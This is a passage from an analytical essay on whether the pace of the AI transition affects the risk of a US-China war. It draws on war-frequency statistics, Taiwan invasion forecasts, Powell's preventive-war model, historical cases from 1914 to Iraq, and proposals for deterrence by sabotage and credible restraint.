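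Clauset's test rules out a dramatic change in the risk, but the rate of large wars could have halved after 1940 without the test detecting it. The data therefore don't settle whether the long peace is real, and the answer considerably affects the estimate. For a transition that takes twenty years on average, lowering $h$ from 2% to 1% would reduce the chance that war comes first from 29% to 17%.

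The record of direct wars between great powers since 1945 is more relevant to the United States and China because it comes from the nuclear age, but it contains very little data. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, which was a great-power war only if China already counted as a great power in 1950. If it did, there has been one such war in 81 years, or about 1.2% a year. If it didn't, there have been none, which is still consistent with a wide range of annual rates. The chance of no war in 81 years is 44% at a rate of 1% a year, 20% at 2%, and 4% at 4%.

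### Forecasts for Taiwan

A historical average doesn't account for conditions specific to the present, such as China's invasion barges and Xi Jinping's age. Forecasters can consider these, and many have tried to for Taiwan.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes prices from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, of about 22% for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. These prices date from between June 2025 and June 2026. The post's author thought the 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet accordingly. Manifold's *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* stood at 20% in July 2025, and its *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May 2026.

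More recent prices are lower. Traders on Polymarket, who bet real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 15.5% in mid-June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026), and at 13% by the end of July, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. If traders had thought the daily risk unchanged, the price would still have fallen to about 14.4% over those six weeks because less time remained, but that accounts for less than half of the actual fall.

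The largest change was on Metaculus, a site where people make forecasts without betting. In July 2025, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) gave a 20% chance of an invasion by 2028. By mid-November it gave 10%, whereas the passage of time alone would have lowered the chance only to about 17%.

People who follow the question closely can differ widely. A commenter on Manifold quotes a group of forecasters who gave a 43% chance of an attempted invasion by 2030, with individual estimates from 20% to 70%.

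Government officials and defence analysts have also become less worried about 2027. In early October 2026, OBOZ.UA's *У США оцінили, чи піде Китай на вторгнення на Тайвань* summarised a Reuters report that American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was unlikely before 2028. One reason was Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has removed many senior officers and may have slowed the armed forces' preparations. The officials expected the risk to rise after Taiwan's 2028 presidential election if the governing party, which defends the island's separate status, wins a fourth consecutive term.

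The same purge might instead make war more likely, if it removed somebody who was holding Xi back. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, judged in March that China's military command was unlikely to launch an attack while it consisted of only Xi and one general, who both had other demanding jobs. But it added that Xi might have dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang considered an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a deadline of 2035.

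### From an invasion to a war between great powers

Most of these forecasts are about a landing. Metaculus counts an invasion only if at least 1,000 Chinese soldiers deploy to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule, so a blockade would not count. Yet a blockade could cut off the supply of chips and give China something to bargain with. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030 and 70% by 2035, although only 90 people had answered that question, compared with 886 for the one about an invasion. They also gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030, and a 3% chance that it would invade any other country in that time.

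To compare the invasion forecasts with the historical record, they have to become yearly rates. A chance $P$ over $T$ years corresponds to a hazard rate of

$$h=-\frac{\ln(1-P)}{T}.$$

Manifold's 32% covered about 3.6 years, so it implies roughly 11% a year. Polymarket's 13% over 1.4 years implies 10%, and Metaculus's 10% over 2.1 years implies 5%.

These rates are well above the 0.6% to 2% a year estimated from Clauset's data for very deadly wars, but they are rates of invasion, which would become a great-power war only if the United States fought. If it fought in half of all invasions, a share chosen only for illustration, the hazard rate of a war between the United States and China would be about 2.5% to 5% a year.

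This may be too high. Manifold's traders risk only play money, and Orrery's page showed only $16,400 of trading on Polymarket in a day. One Manifold trader complained that unclear rules about blockades made it hard to work out a fair price. More importantly, the forecasts cover the years that people have worried about most. An observer in 1961 might have given an equally alarming forecast for Berlin, and no war followed.

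Of the three rates in the table, the lowest is Clauset's for a war as deadly as the Second World War, and the highest comes from the Taiwan markets. For each rate, the chance of a war that changes control is again based on the assumption that 30% of wars do so.

| Hazard rate of war | Average time to completion | Chance that war comes first | Chance of a war that changes control |
|---|---|---|---|
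| 0.6% a year | 5 years | 3% | 1% |
| 0.6% a year | 20 years | 11% | 3% |
| 2% a year | 5 years | 9% | 3% |
| 2% a year | 20 years | 29% | 9% |
| 5% a year | 5 years | 20% | 6% |
| 5% a year | 20 years | 50% | 15% |

A rate of 2% a year is a reasonable middle estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The bottom row is the least plausible because it assumes that the risk forecasters see in the next few years will last for decades.

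### How a smaller war could grow

A war between great powers can begin as a smaller war that neither of them planned to join. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how the fighting in wars from 1946 to 2008 changed from year to year. It found that large wars become large because the fighting escalates. They are not unusually long and do not usually start with intense fighting. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that deaths will roughly double and a 1% risk that they will rise at least tenfold.

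Fighting decreases from one year to the next about as often as it increases, and in civil wars it tends to ease once it becomes very intense. Wars between states remain as likely to grow as to shrink, however large they have become. Clauset and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that states can keep expanding their armies through taxes and conscription, and that alliances can bring in more countries. They had year-by-year changes from only 18 wars between states, though, so they relied mainly on the pattern from civil wars. Without escalation, their model could not produce the largest wars of the past two centuries.

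A government that starts a limited war over Taiwan therefore cannot be confident that it will stay limited. But the data measure deaths, not the number of participants, so they are weaker evidence of how likely the United States would be to join.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how often smaller wars, including civil wars and wars in which great powers arm opposite sides, might escalate. They multiply how often such wars start by the chance that rival great powers become involved, the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses that pressure. They also consider an indirect route, in which smaller wars worsen relations between great powers and so make crises elsewhere more dangerous.

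They judge from case studies which way each factor will move as AI advances, without putting numbers into either calculation. They express their confidence with a scale of verbal probabilities that British intelligence analysts use. They think great powers are likely to become involved more often, partly because AI-enabled weapons make involvement cheaper and easier to deny. They also think escalation is likely to become more common, since autonomous weapons may attack the wrong target and leaders will have less time to decide. They are less confident that crises will become harder to calm. Fake videos and false reports could mislead governments, but AI could also improve early warning. They stress that the total effect may be small.

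A small change in how often diplomats defuse crises can greatly change the risk of a great-power war. To take some invented numbers, suppose two regional wars start each year, rival great powers back opposite sides in a fifth of them, and a quarter of those produce serious pressure to escalate. If diplomats defuse 95% of these cases, the risk of a great-power war is 0.5% a year. If they defuse 90%, the risk doubles to 1%.

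The best evidence against this route is the Cold War, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars but never fought each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was real and that governments managed it, sometimes only just. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. That figure is ambiguous evidence of danger, since a system in which officers dismissed more than a thousand false alarms may have been fairly robust. A stronger reply is that even if each of forty such wars had carried a 2% risk of a superpower war, there would still have been a 45% chance that none occurred.

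A state may also back a proxy to avoid a direct clash. Russia did so in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and tension with NATO rose most sharply after Russia sent in its own army in 2022. So more involvement by great powers does not always mean more danger.

Adding a separate risk for smaller wars to the historical rate would count the same wars twice, because Clauset's data already include wars that began small, such as the First World War, which grew out of a crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Smaller wars raise the estimate only if they have become more frequent or more likely to spread. Some evidence suggests they have become more frequent. Researchers counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

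Traders saw little immediate connection between the US-Iran war and the risk of an invasion of Taiwan. TradingPedia reported that hopes of peace pushed oil prices down by more than 5% in June 2026, but the Polymarket price for an invasion of Taiwan did not move. This is weak evidence, because the market was small and a change in the risk might take months to become clear.

### When the rates change, or change together

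Forecasters expect the annual risk of an invasion of Taiwan to fall over time rather than stay constant. In July 2025, Metaculus gave a 20% chance of an invasion by 2028, 30% by 2030 and 41% by 2035. These figures imply an annual risk of about 9% until 2028, 7% in 2028 and 2029, and little more than 3% after that. On these forecasts, an invasion before the end of the transition would be only 11 percentage points more likely if the transition ended in 2035 instead of 2030.

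Part of that decline may come from uncertainty rather than an expected change in the world. Suppose nobody knows whether the true rate is 1% or 10% a year. Each year without a war makes the lower rate more likely, so the forecast for later years falls even though the true rate never changes. The American officials who worry about the period after 2028, by contrast, fear that the risk itself will rise after a particular event.

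If the rate changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces $hT$. Five years at 5% followed by fifteen at 1% add up to 0.40, the same as twenty years at 2%, so both give a 33% chance of war over the twenty years. But a five-year transition would carry a 22% chance in the first case and 10% in the second, so a fast transition avoids less of the danger if most of it comes early.

The model also treats the risk of war and the speed of AI as independent, although the same events could affect both. Rivalry between the United States and China might raise the risk of war and encourage both countries to spend more on AI. A trade conflict might also raise the risk, but slow AI by making chips scarcer.

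The chance that war comes first depends partly on whether AI arrives sooner in tense futures or in calm ones. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a tense one where the hazard rate of war is 3% a year and a calm one where it is 1%. If AI takes five years on average in the tense future and twenty in the calm one, the overall chance that war comes first is 15%. If AI takes twenty years on average in the tense future and five in the calm one, the chance is 21%. Both cases have the same average hazard rate and the same average time to AI, so estimating the two separately would miss the difference.

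AI progress could also affect the risk of war directly, by changing a state's reasons to attack.

### Whether the risk follows the calendar or the technology

All these rates are in wars per calendar year. But AI might bring ten years of technical change in one year, and the yearly risk of war could rise with it. The exposure argument depends heavily on whether this happens.

Suppose the transition contains a fixed amount of technical change, $K$, however long it takes. The total risk that builds up over the transition can then have a part that depends on time and a part that depends on technology:

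$$P(\text{war})=1-e^{-(aT+bK)}.$$

The table shows three versions that all give a 33% chance of war over twenty years.

| What the risk follows | Chance of war in a 2-year transition | Chance of war in a 20-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar only ($a=0.02$, $bK=0$) | 4% | 33% |
| Both equally over 20 years ($a=0.01$, $bK=0.2$) | 20% | 33% |
| The technology only ($a=0$, $bK=0.4$) | 33% | 33% |

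In the bottom row, a slow transition is no more exposed to war than a fast one, and the exposure argument fails completely.

Judging by history, the risk of war seems to build up with each year that passes rather than with each advance in technology. Over the period Clauset studied, populations and economies grew enormously and armies went from muskets to nuclear missiles, yet wars between states kept starting at about the same rate per year. If each advance in technology had carried a fixed risk of war, wars should have become much more frequent as the advances came faster.

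This evidence is limited because 95 wars is a small sample and other changes, such as nuclear deterrence, may have hidden a rise. A more serious limitation is that earlier growth never made leaders think faster; a cabinet meeting took about as long in 1990 as in 1850. If AI systems advised governments or made decisions for them, a crisis that once developed over months might develop in days, and the number of crises in a year could rise sharply.

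But faster thinking would not necessarily mean more wars. The number of people making important decisions also grew over the past two centuries, and the frequency of wars did not rise with it. Governments might prefer AI that takes longer and decides better, and better judgement could help them avoid wars they would lose. As long as people make the final decision to fight, they limit how fast a crisis can move.

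A longer transition probably raises the chance of some kinds of war more than others. If a state goes to war because it fears its rival's next AI system, the timing should depend on how fast AI advances. The causes of a war over Taiwan that is unrelated to AI mostly develop with the passing years, whatever the pace of AI. China needs time to build landing ships and train crews, Xi is aging, and Taiwan elects a president every four years. A two-year transition could fit between two of those elections, while a twenty-year one would include five.

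## Whether states go to war to stop a rival's rise

A government that fears its rival's next AI system has a reason to attack before that system is ready. The temptation depends mainly on how quickly the government expects the balance of power to shift. A slow transition could therefore carry less risk of preventive war than a fast one, even if it lasts many years longer, although this depends on how patient governments are and how much they would lose in a war.

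### Why a promise may not keep the peace

Suppose two states dispute something valuable, such as influence over a region, and one of them is getting stronger. Because war is destructive, some way of dividing what they dispute would leave both better off than fighting. The rising state could promise to respect that division, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court can enforce the promise. A rising state's inability to bind itself not to exploit its future strength is called the commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will become.

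A simple version of Powell's argument shows how fast a shift has to be. Let the prize be worth 1 a year, and let $d$, the discount factor, be the value today of getting the prize next year. Holding the prize for ever is then worth $1+d+d^2+\dots=1/(1-d)$. The declining state would win a war now with probability $p$, and the winner would keep the whole prize for ever. The war would cost the declining state $c$, measured in years of the whole prize. Fighting now is therefore worth

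$$W_0=\frac{p}{1-d}-c.$$

If the declining state waits a year, its chance of winning falls by $s$, and fighting is then worth

$$W_1=\frac{p-s}{1-d}-c.$$

The most that the rising state can offer this year is the whole prize, which is worth 1. Next year it will offer only just enough to prevent an attack, so the declining state can expect no more than $W_1$ from then on. It attacks now if $W_0>1+dW_1$, which simplifies to

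$$\frac{ds}{1-d}>1-p+c(1-d).$$

The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its position weaken for a year. The right side is what it gains by waiting, which is the extra share of this year's prize that its rival can concede plus the benefit of delaying the cost of war.

Suppose a declining state values next year's gains at 90% of this year's ($d=0.9$), has a 50% chance of winning a war now ($p=0.5$), and would lose the equivalent of two years of the prize by fighting ($c=2$). It attacks if its chance of winning is falling by more than about 8 percentage points a year. If its chance will fall steadily from 50% to 10% over four years, it loses 10 points a year. Fighting now is worth 3 years of the prize and waiting is worth at most 2.8, so it attacks. If the same fall takes twenty years, it loses only 2 points a year, and its rival can keep the peace this year by conceding 48%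 of that year's prize.

In the four-year case, permanently giving the declining state a share of slightly more than 30% would also prevent war, and the rising state would gladly agree. But four years later, the declining state would have so little chance of winning that it would expect a war to do it more harm than good. The rising state would then have no reason to keep giving it that share.

### How far a slower shift helps

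The result is very sensitive to how much governments care about the future. The table keeps $p$ at 0.5 and $c$ at 2.

| Discount factor | Yearly shift that triggers an attack | Longest period over which a 40-point shift triggers one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.8 points | 5 years |
| 0.95 | 3.2 points | 12 years |
| 0.98 | 1.1 points | 36 years |

The formula shows that spreading the same shift over more years makes an attack less attractive, however patient a government is. But a government in the bottom row would attack even if the shift took twenty years. Nobody knows which row best describes the governments in Washington and Beijing, so the formula does not prove that a slow transition is safe.

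A slow transition could also include a sudden shift. Suppose power shifts by 1 point a year for fifteen years, then by 10 points a year once AI starts to speed up its own development. With a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state would accept the shift for the first fifteen years and attack in the sixteenth.

The formula holds only if fighting next year would still be worthwhile. If it would not, the declining state can accept this year's offer and then give up the contest, which is worth at least 1. With the original numbers, fighting now is worth $5-c$, so the state never attacks if its losses from war, $c$, would exceed four years of the prize, however fast its rival is rising. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses than that. The exception is a state that expects its rival to destroy it, because giving up would then be worth far less than zero.

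The model also assumes that war settles the matter permanently. If victory secured the prize for only ten years, with nothing afterwards, fighting now would be worth about 1.3 in the four-year example and waiting could be worth 1.5, so the state would no longer attack. The model further assumes that both sides are fully informed, which they were not in the historical cases.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

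Germany's fear of Russia before the First World War is the classic case. Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. German war plans relied on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign minister, said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. Jagow refused to bring about a war, but in July he too wrote that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers.

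If German leaders thought their chance of winning would fall from 50% to 20% in three years, they expected to lose 10 percentage points a year, enough for an attack in the first example. None of them made such a calculation, but Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who was chancellor in 1914, later conceded that the war had in a sense been preventive.

Richard Ned Lebow argues in his 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity* that states often don't attack when they have a temporary military advantage. Germany did not attack in 1905, when it had a better chance than in 1914 because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Fear of decline therefore can't explain the First World War by itself. The assassination of the Austrian heir and Austria-Hungary's desire to punish Serbia also pushed Germany, its ally, towards war in 1914. Some German leaders hoped to keep the war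 small, and fear of Russia's future strength helps to explain why they accepted the risk that it would spread.

The war also failed to settle the matter. It destroyed both the German and Russian monarchies, and Germany was fighting again within 25 years. German leaders had misjudged their prospects, partly because many hoped Britain would stay out. The formula may describe how they reasoned, but their estimates of $p$ and $c$ were wrong.

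### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. If states usually attacked to prevent a coming shift in power, an American attack should have been likely in those years. Some Americans argued for one. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it could threaten America.

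The mathematician John von Neumann is the most famous advocate of preventive war, but the evidence about him is thin. He supposedly remarked that if someone proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, why not one o'clock. The remark comes from Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life* magazine in February 1957, so von Neumann could not confirm or deny it. Blair dates it to 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, but adds that von Neumann had wanted to use atomic weapons before the Soviet Union got its own.

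Von Neumann's own statements are better evidence. In November 1951 he wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former atomic energy commissioner, that he expected a total war with the Soviet Union, and he called for arming as fast as possible. In 1955 he told a Senate committee that he was more militaristic than most people. Both statements make the remark plausible, but he didn't propose a surprise attack in either, and there is little sign that his private views on such an attack affected policy.

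The advocates of preventive war lost partly because such a war would have been long, with heavy losses. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

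American leaders also did not know how little time they had. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that expects the shift to come four years later than it does will not feel the pressure the model predicts.

Moral and political objections, which the formula leaves out, also mattered. Public calls for preventive war were loudest in 1950, when America had lost its atomic monopoly but was still far ahead. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of that year, rejected the idea as ineffective and repugnant to many Americans. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech calling for a war to compel peace, the administration disowned it. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites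 within a week.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state can stop a rival's rise without a full war if it can destroy the source of the rival's growing strength. President Kennedy's officials considered doing this to China. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much and that an attack might only delay it. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

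In the model's terms, the officials thought that $s$ was small and that an attack would settle little. In 1969, after border clashes with China, the Soviet Union considered its own strike and sounded out the Americans, who disapproved. It did not attack either, and by then China could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began to operate. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so Israel could expect little retaliation. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. That programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and United Nations inspectors dismantled what remained.

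In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro use this case in *Known Unknowns* (2014) to question the assumption that states have full information about their rivals. If a state could see its rival's weapons programme, it could threaten to attack unless the programme stopped, and the rival would usually have reason to stop. War is more likely when the state cannot tell whether a programme exists. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme but could not convince its enemies that it had.

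These cases suggest that the harm an attacker expects to suffer matters at least as much as the speed of a rival's rise. Israel struck a country that could do little to retaliate, whereas the United States held back from war with the Soviet army. Germany is the counterexample, since it risked war with several great powers. None of the three faced an enemy that already had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both would if they fought over AI.

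### Who might attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply research on preventive war to AGI. They conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

In their framework, the risk depends on four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to $s$, $p$ and $c$. The fourth is built into the formula, which assumes that the rising state will use its strength to demand more. A government that expected a stronger rival to remain friendly would have much less reason to attack.

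The formula also suggests why a monopolist might be more dangerous. With the other values as in the first example, a state with AGI and a 90% chance of winning a war attacks when that chance is falling by as little as 3.3 percentage points a year. An evenly matched state attacks only when the fall reaches 7.8 points a year. The monopolist's threshold is lower because it is more confident of winning and has less to gain from any concession. It would attack to prevent a 40-point fall that took up to about twelve years, compared with five years for the evenly matched state. A ten-year transition would therefore restrain the evenly matched state but not the monopolist.

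The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it had a nuclear monopoly. This is evidence against the idea that a state with a monopoly on AGI would attack a rival to keep it. But fifty atomic bombs would not have given the United States an easy victory. If AGI gave its owner a much greater advantage, the precedent would be less reassuring. To attack a nuclear-armed rival, the owner would also have to believe that it could prevent retaliation, and Fearon thinks it could not be confident of doing so.

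In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic's co-founder Clark infers from the research that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect rapid change, explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. According to the passages Clark quotes, leaders might gamble on war if they believed that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that they could stop it without starting a general war. The second belief is hard to hold if the rival has nuclear weapons.

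Other writers think the danger is greater. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the published estimates of this risk and Burdette's work at the low end. These estimates are all judgements about something that has never happened, so counting past cases cannot show which is right.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and missile strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Rendall and colleagues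 also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, because so many advanced chips come from there. AI would then be one cause of the war, alongside the existing dispute.

The Cuban missile crisis supports the claim that leaders will run nuclear risks. It is weaker evidence that they will start a preventive war, since Kennedy chose a blockade and a negotiated deal over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted.

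### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues distinguishes two steps toward a war over AI. Leaders first need a motive, such as insecurity or a belief that they cannot lose. They must then decide that force would serve them better than the alternatives, given the risks they see. Debates about AI mostly concern the first step, but many states have had a motive for war and no attractive way to act on it.

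China's leaders may have no motive to attack. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expect to steal or copy the results and then put them to better use. Bombing American laboratories would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Waiting to copy would become less attractive if American companies greatly improved their security.

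*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. It adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, which may sometimes be unworkable. If Chinese leaders agree, they will expect a smaller and slower shift in power than many Americans do, and will have less reason to attack.

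The reaction to the report also shows how a rival could misread American plans. In its summary, CNAS recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presents the report as a proposal for military strikes. A think tank does not speak for the government in either case, but Chinese officials who took the headline as a sign of American plans might begin to prepare for an attack that nobody had ordered.

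Clark points out a trade-off between informing leaders about powerful AI and keeping the peace. Leaders who take AGI more seriously may be more willing to attack a rival that is close to it. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence will underestimate the risk of losing control of it, as Rendall and colleagues note. They may also be less prepared for a sudden breakthrough and have only days to decide how to respond.

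### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a plan for deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would make such a bid. The plan includes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a general war.

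Sabotage would let a declining state slow its rival with smaller losses than the war in Powell's model. But the analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur would have to act first, against a research project, because of what the project might produce. Even successful sabotage might delay the rival by only a few months, and the saboteur would then have to repeat it against an angry and better-defended rival.

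Critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work. Another critique, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Attackers may also be hard to identify. Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and making peace more rewarding. Threatening punishment works less well against cyberattacks, assassinations or faults that look like accidents than against a missile strike, whose origin is obvious. A state that thought it could sabotage its rival secretly might not be deterred at all.

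In that case, both sides might carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors want them only to threaten. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the basic model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Repeating the game does too, although repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

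These results depend on the payoffs. If sabotage carried a high enough risk of retaliation, it would not always be the better choice, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The model is more useful for showing what would have to be true for sabotage to become routine than for predicting that it will.

The strategies also differ on whether data centres should be easy to attack. Mutual sabotage requires them to remain vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash would disperse and harden them, so that an attacker could not stop AGI by hitting a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' new weapons, without trying to slow AI down. Hardening makes a limited attack less likely to succeed and so less tempting.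 But it doesn't reduce the fear that motivates an attack, and a desperate state that could no longer stop its rival with sabotage might consider more destructive options.

Data centres are currently vulnerable to attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media claimed that one of them, in Bahrain, was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strikes were part of a wider war, so they are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop AI development.

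### Making restraint believable

The commitment problem would disappear if the rising state could bind itself. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it became able to. They want to protect the United States from a preventive war, and they cite a precedent from the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

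Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because a rival will have several doubts. It may not be sure that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it for trampling. Powell's formula shows how much these doubts could matter. Let $q$ be the chance that the shift happens and the rising state exploits it, and suppose that otherwise the declining state's position stays the same. The expected yearly shift is then $qs$, and the state attacks if

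$$\frac{dqs}{1-d}>1-p+c(1-d).$$

With the values from the first example and a shift of 10 points a year, the declining state attacks only if $q$ is more than 78%. If it gives each of the three conditions a 70% chance, given the earlier ones, $q$ is about 34%, and it would tolerate a possible shift of up to about 23 points a year. A modest increase in its confidence could prevent a war. A state that expected trampling to destroy it would tolerate much less risk, because the formula counts defeat only as the loss of the prize.

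A promise is more believable if the state making it would suffer for breaking it or for making it insincerely. The United States could stake its reputation on a public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it, and foreign governments could not punish a United States that no longer needed their cooperation.

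There are two deeper difficulties. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a much more powerful United States. If AI made the economy ten times as large, a penalty of $1 trillion would be a tenth as large relative to national income. An aggressive government could act with restraint until it was far ahead, and then pay the penalty. Second, intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible, so evidence that today's leaders are sincere is little help in predicting what their successors will do.

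Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. They sketch measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing who may authorise their use. Rivals would need to be able to check that these limits existed and that nobody could secretly remove them. Written rules are easy to change, and the more robust mechanisms depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

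More time would help with the technology but would do less to build trust in American intentions. A twenty-year transition would include five presidential elections, and any of them could bring in a government that wanted to remove the limits.

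## Whether past wars changed who controlled a new technology

A war may not change who controls a new technology. Britain's industrial lead was larger after more than twenty years of war with France than before, but Germany lost its near-monopoly in dyes after 1914 and its rocket engineers after 1945. To judge how far the wars caused these changes, it helps to know who led beforehand, how the fighting affected people, factories, patents and markets, and how long the changes lasted. The hardest part is to guess what would have happened without the wars.

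### Britain and the wars with France

Britain already led the world in mechanised cotton spinning and steam power when it went to war with revolutionary France in 1793. Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered spinning mill in 1771, and James Watt's improved steam engine had been in use since 1776. Apart from short truces, the war lasted until 1815.

Economic historians disagree about whether the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France held Britain's economy back. Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1984 that the government's enormous war loans used up savings that would otherwise have gone into private investment, and that this helps explain why the economy grew so slowly before the 1820s. O'Brien (2017), in *The contributions of warfare with revolutionary and Napoleonic France to the consolidation*, argues that historians have overstated the harm done by diverting labour, capital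 and technical knowledge to the war. He counts a more skilled and disciplined workforce and the prevention of a French invasion among the benefits. He accepts that nobody can measure the balance but judges it positive for British industry.

Part of this disagreement is about what to compare the war with. The war may well have slowed Britain relative to a long peace, but a French occupation would have been far worse.

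A country can also keep its lead while growing slowly, if the war hurts its rivals more. The economic historian Kevin O'Rourke estimated from price changes that annual losses were 1.7–1.8% in Britain, 3–4% in France and 5–6% in the United States. Britain lost least because its navy controlled the seas. These figures measure economic welfare rather than technology, but they suggest that the war weakened Britain's competitors more than it weakened Britain.

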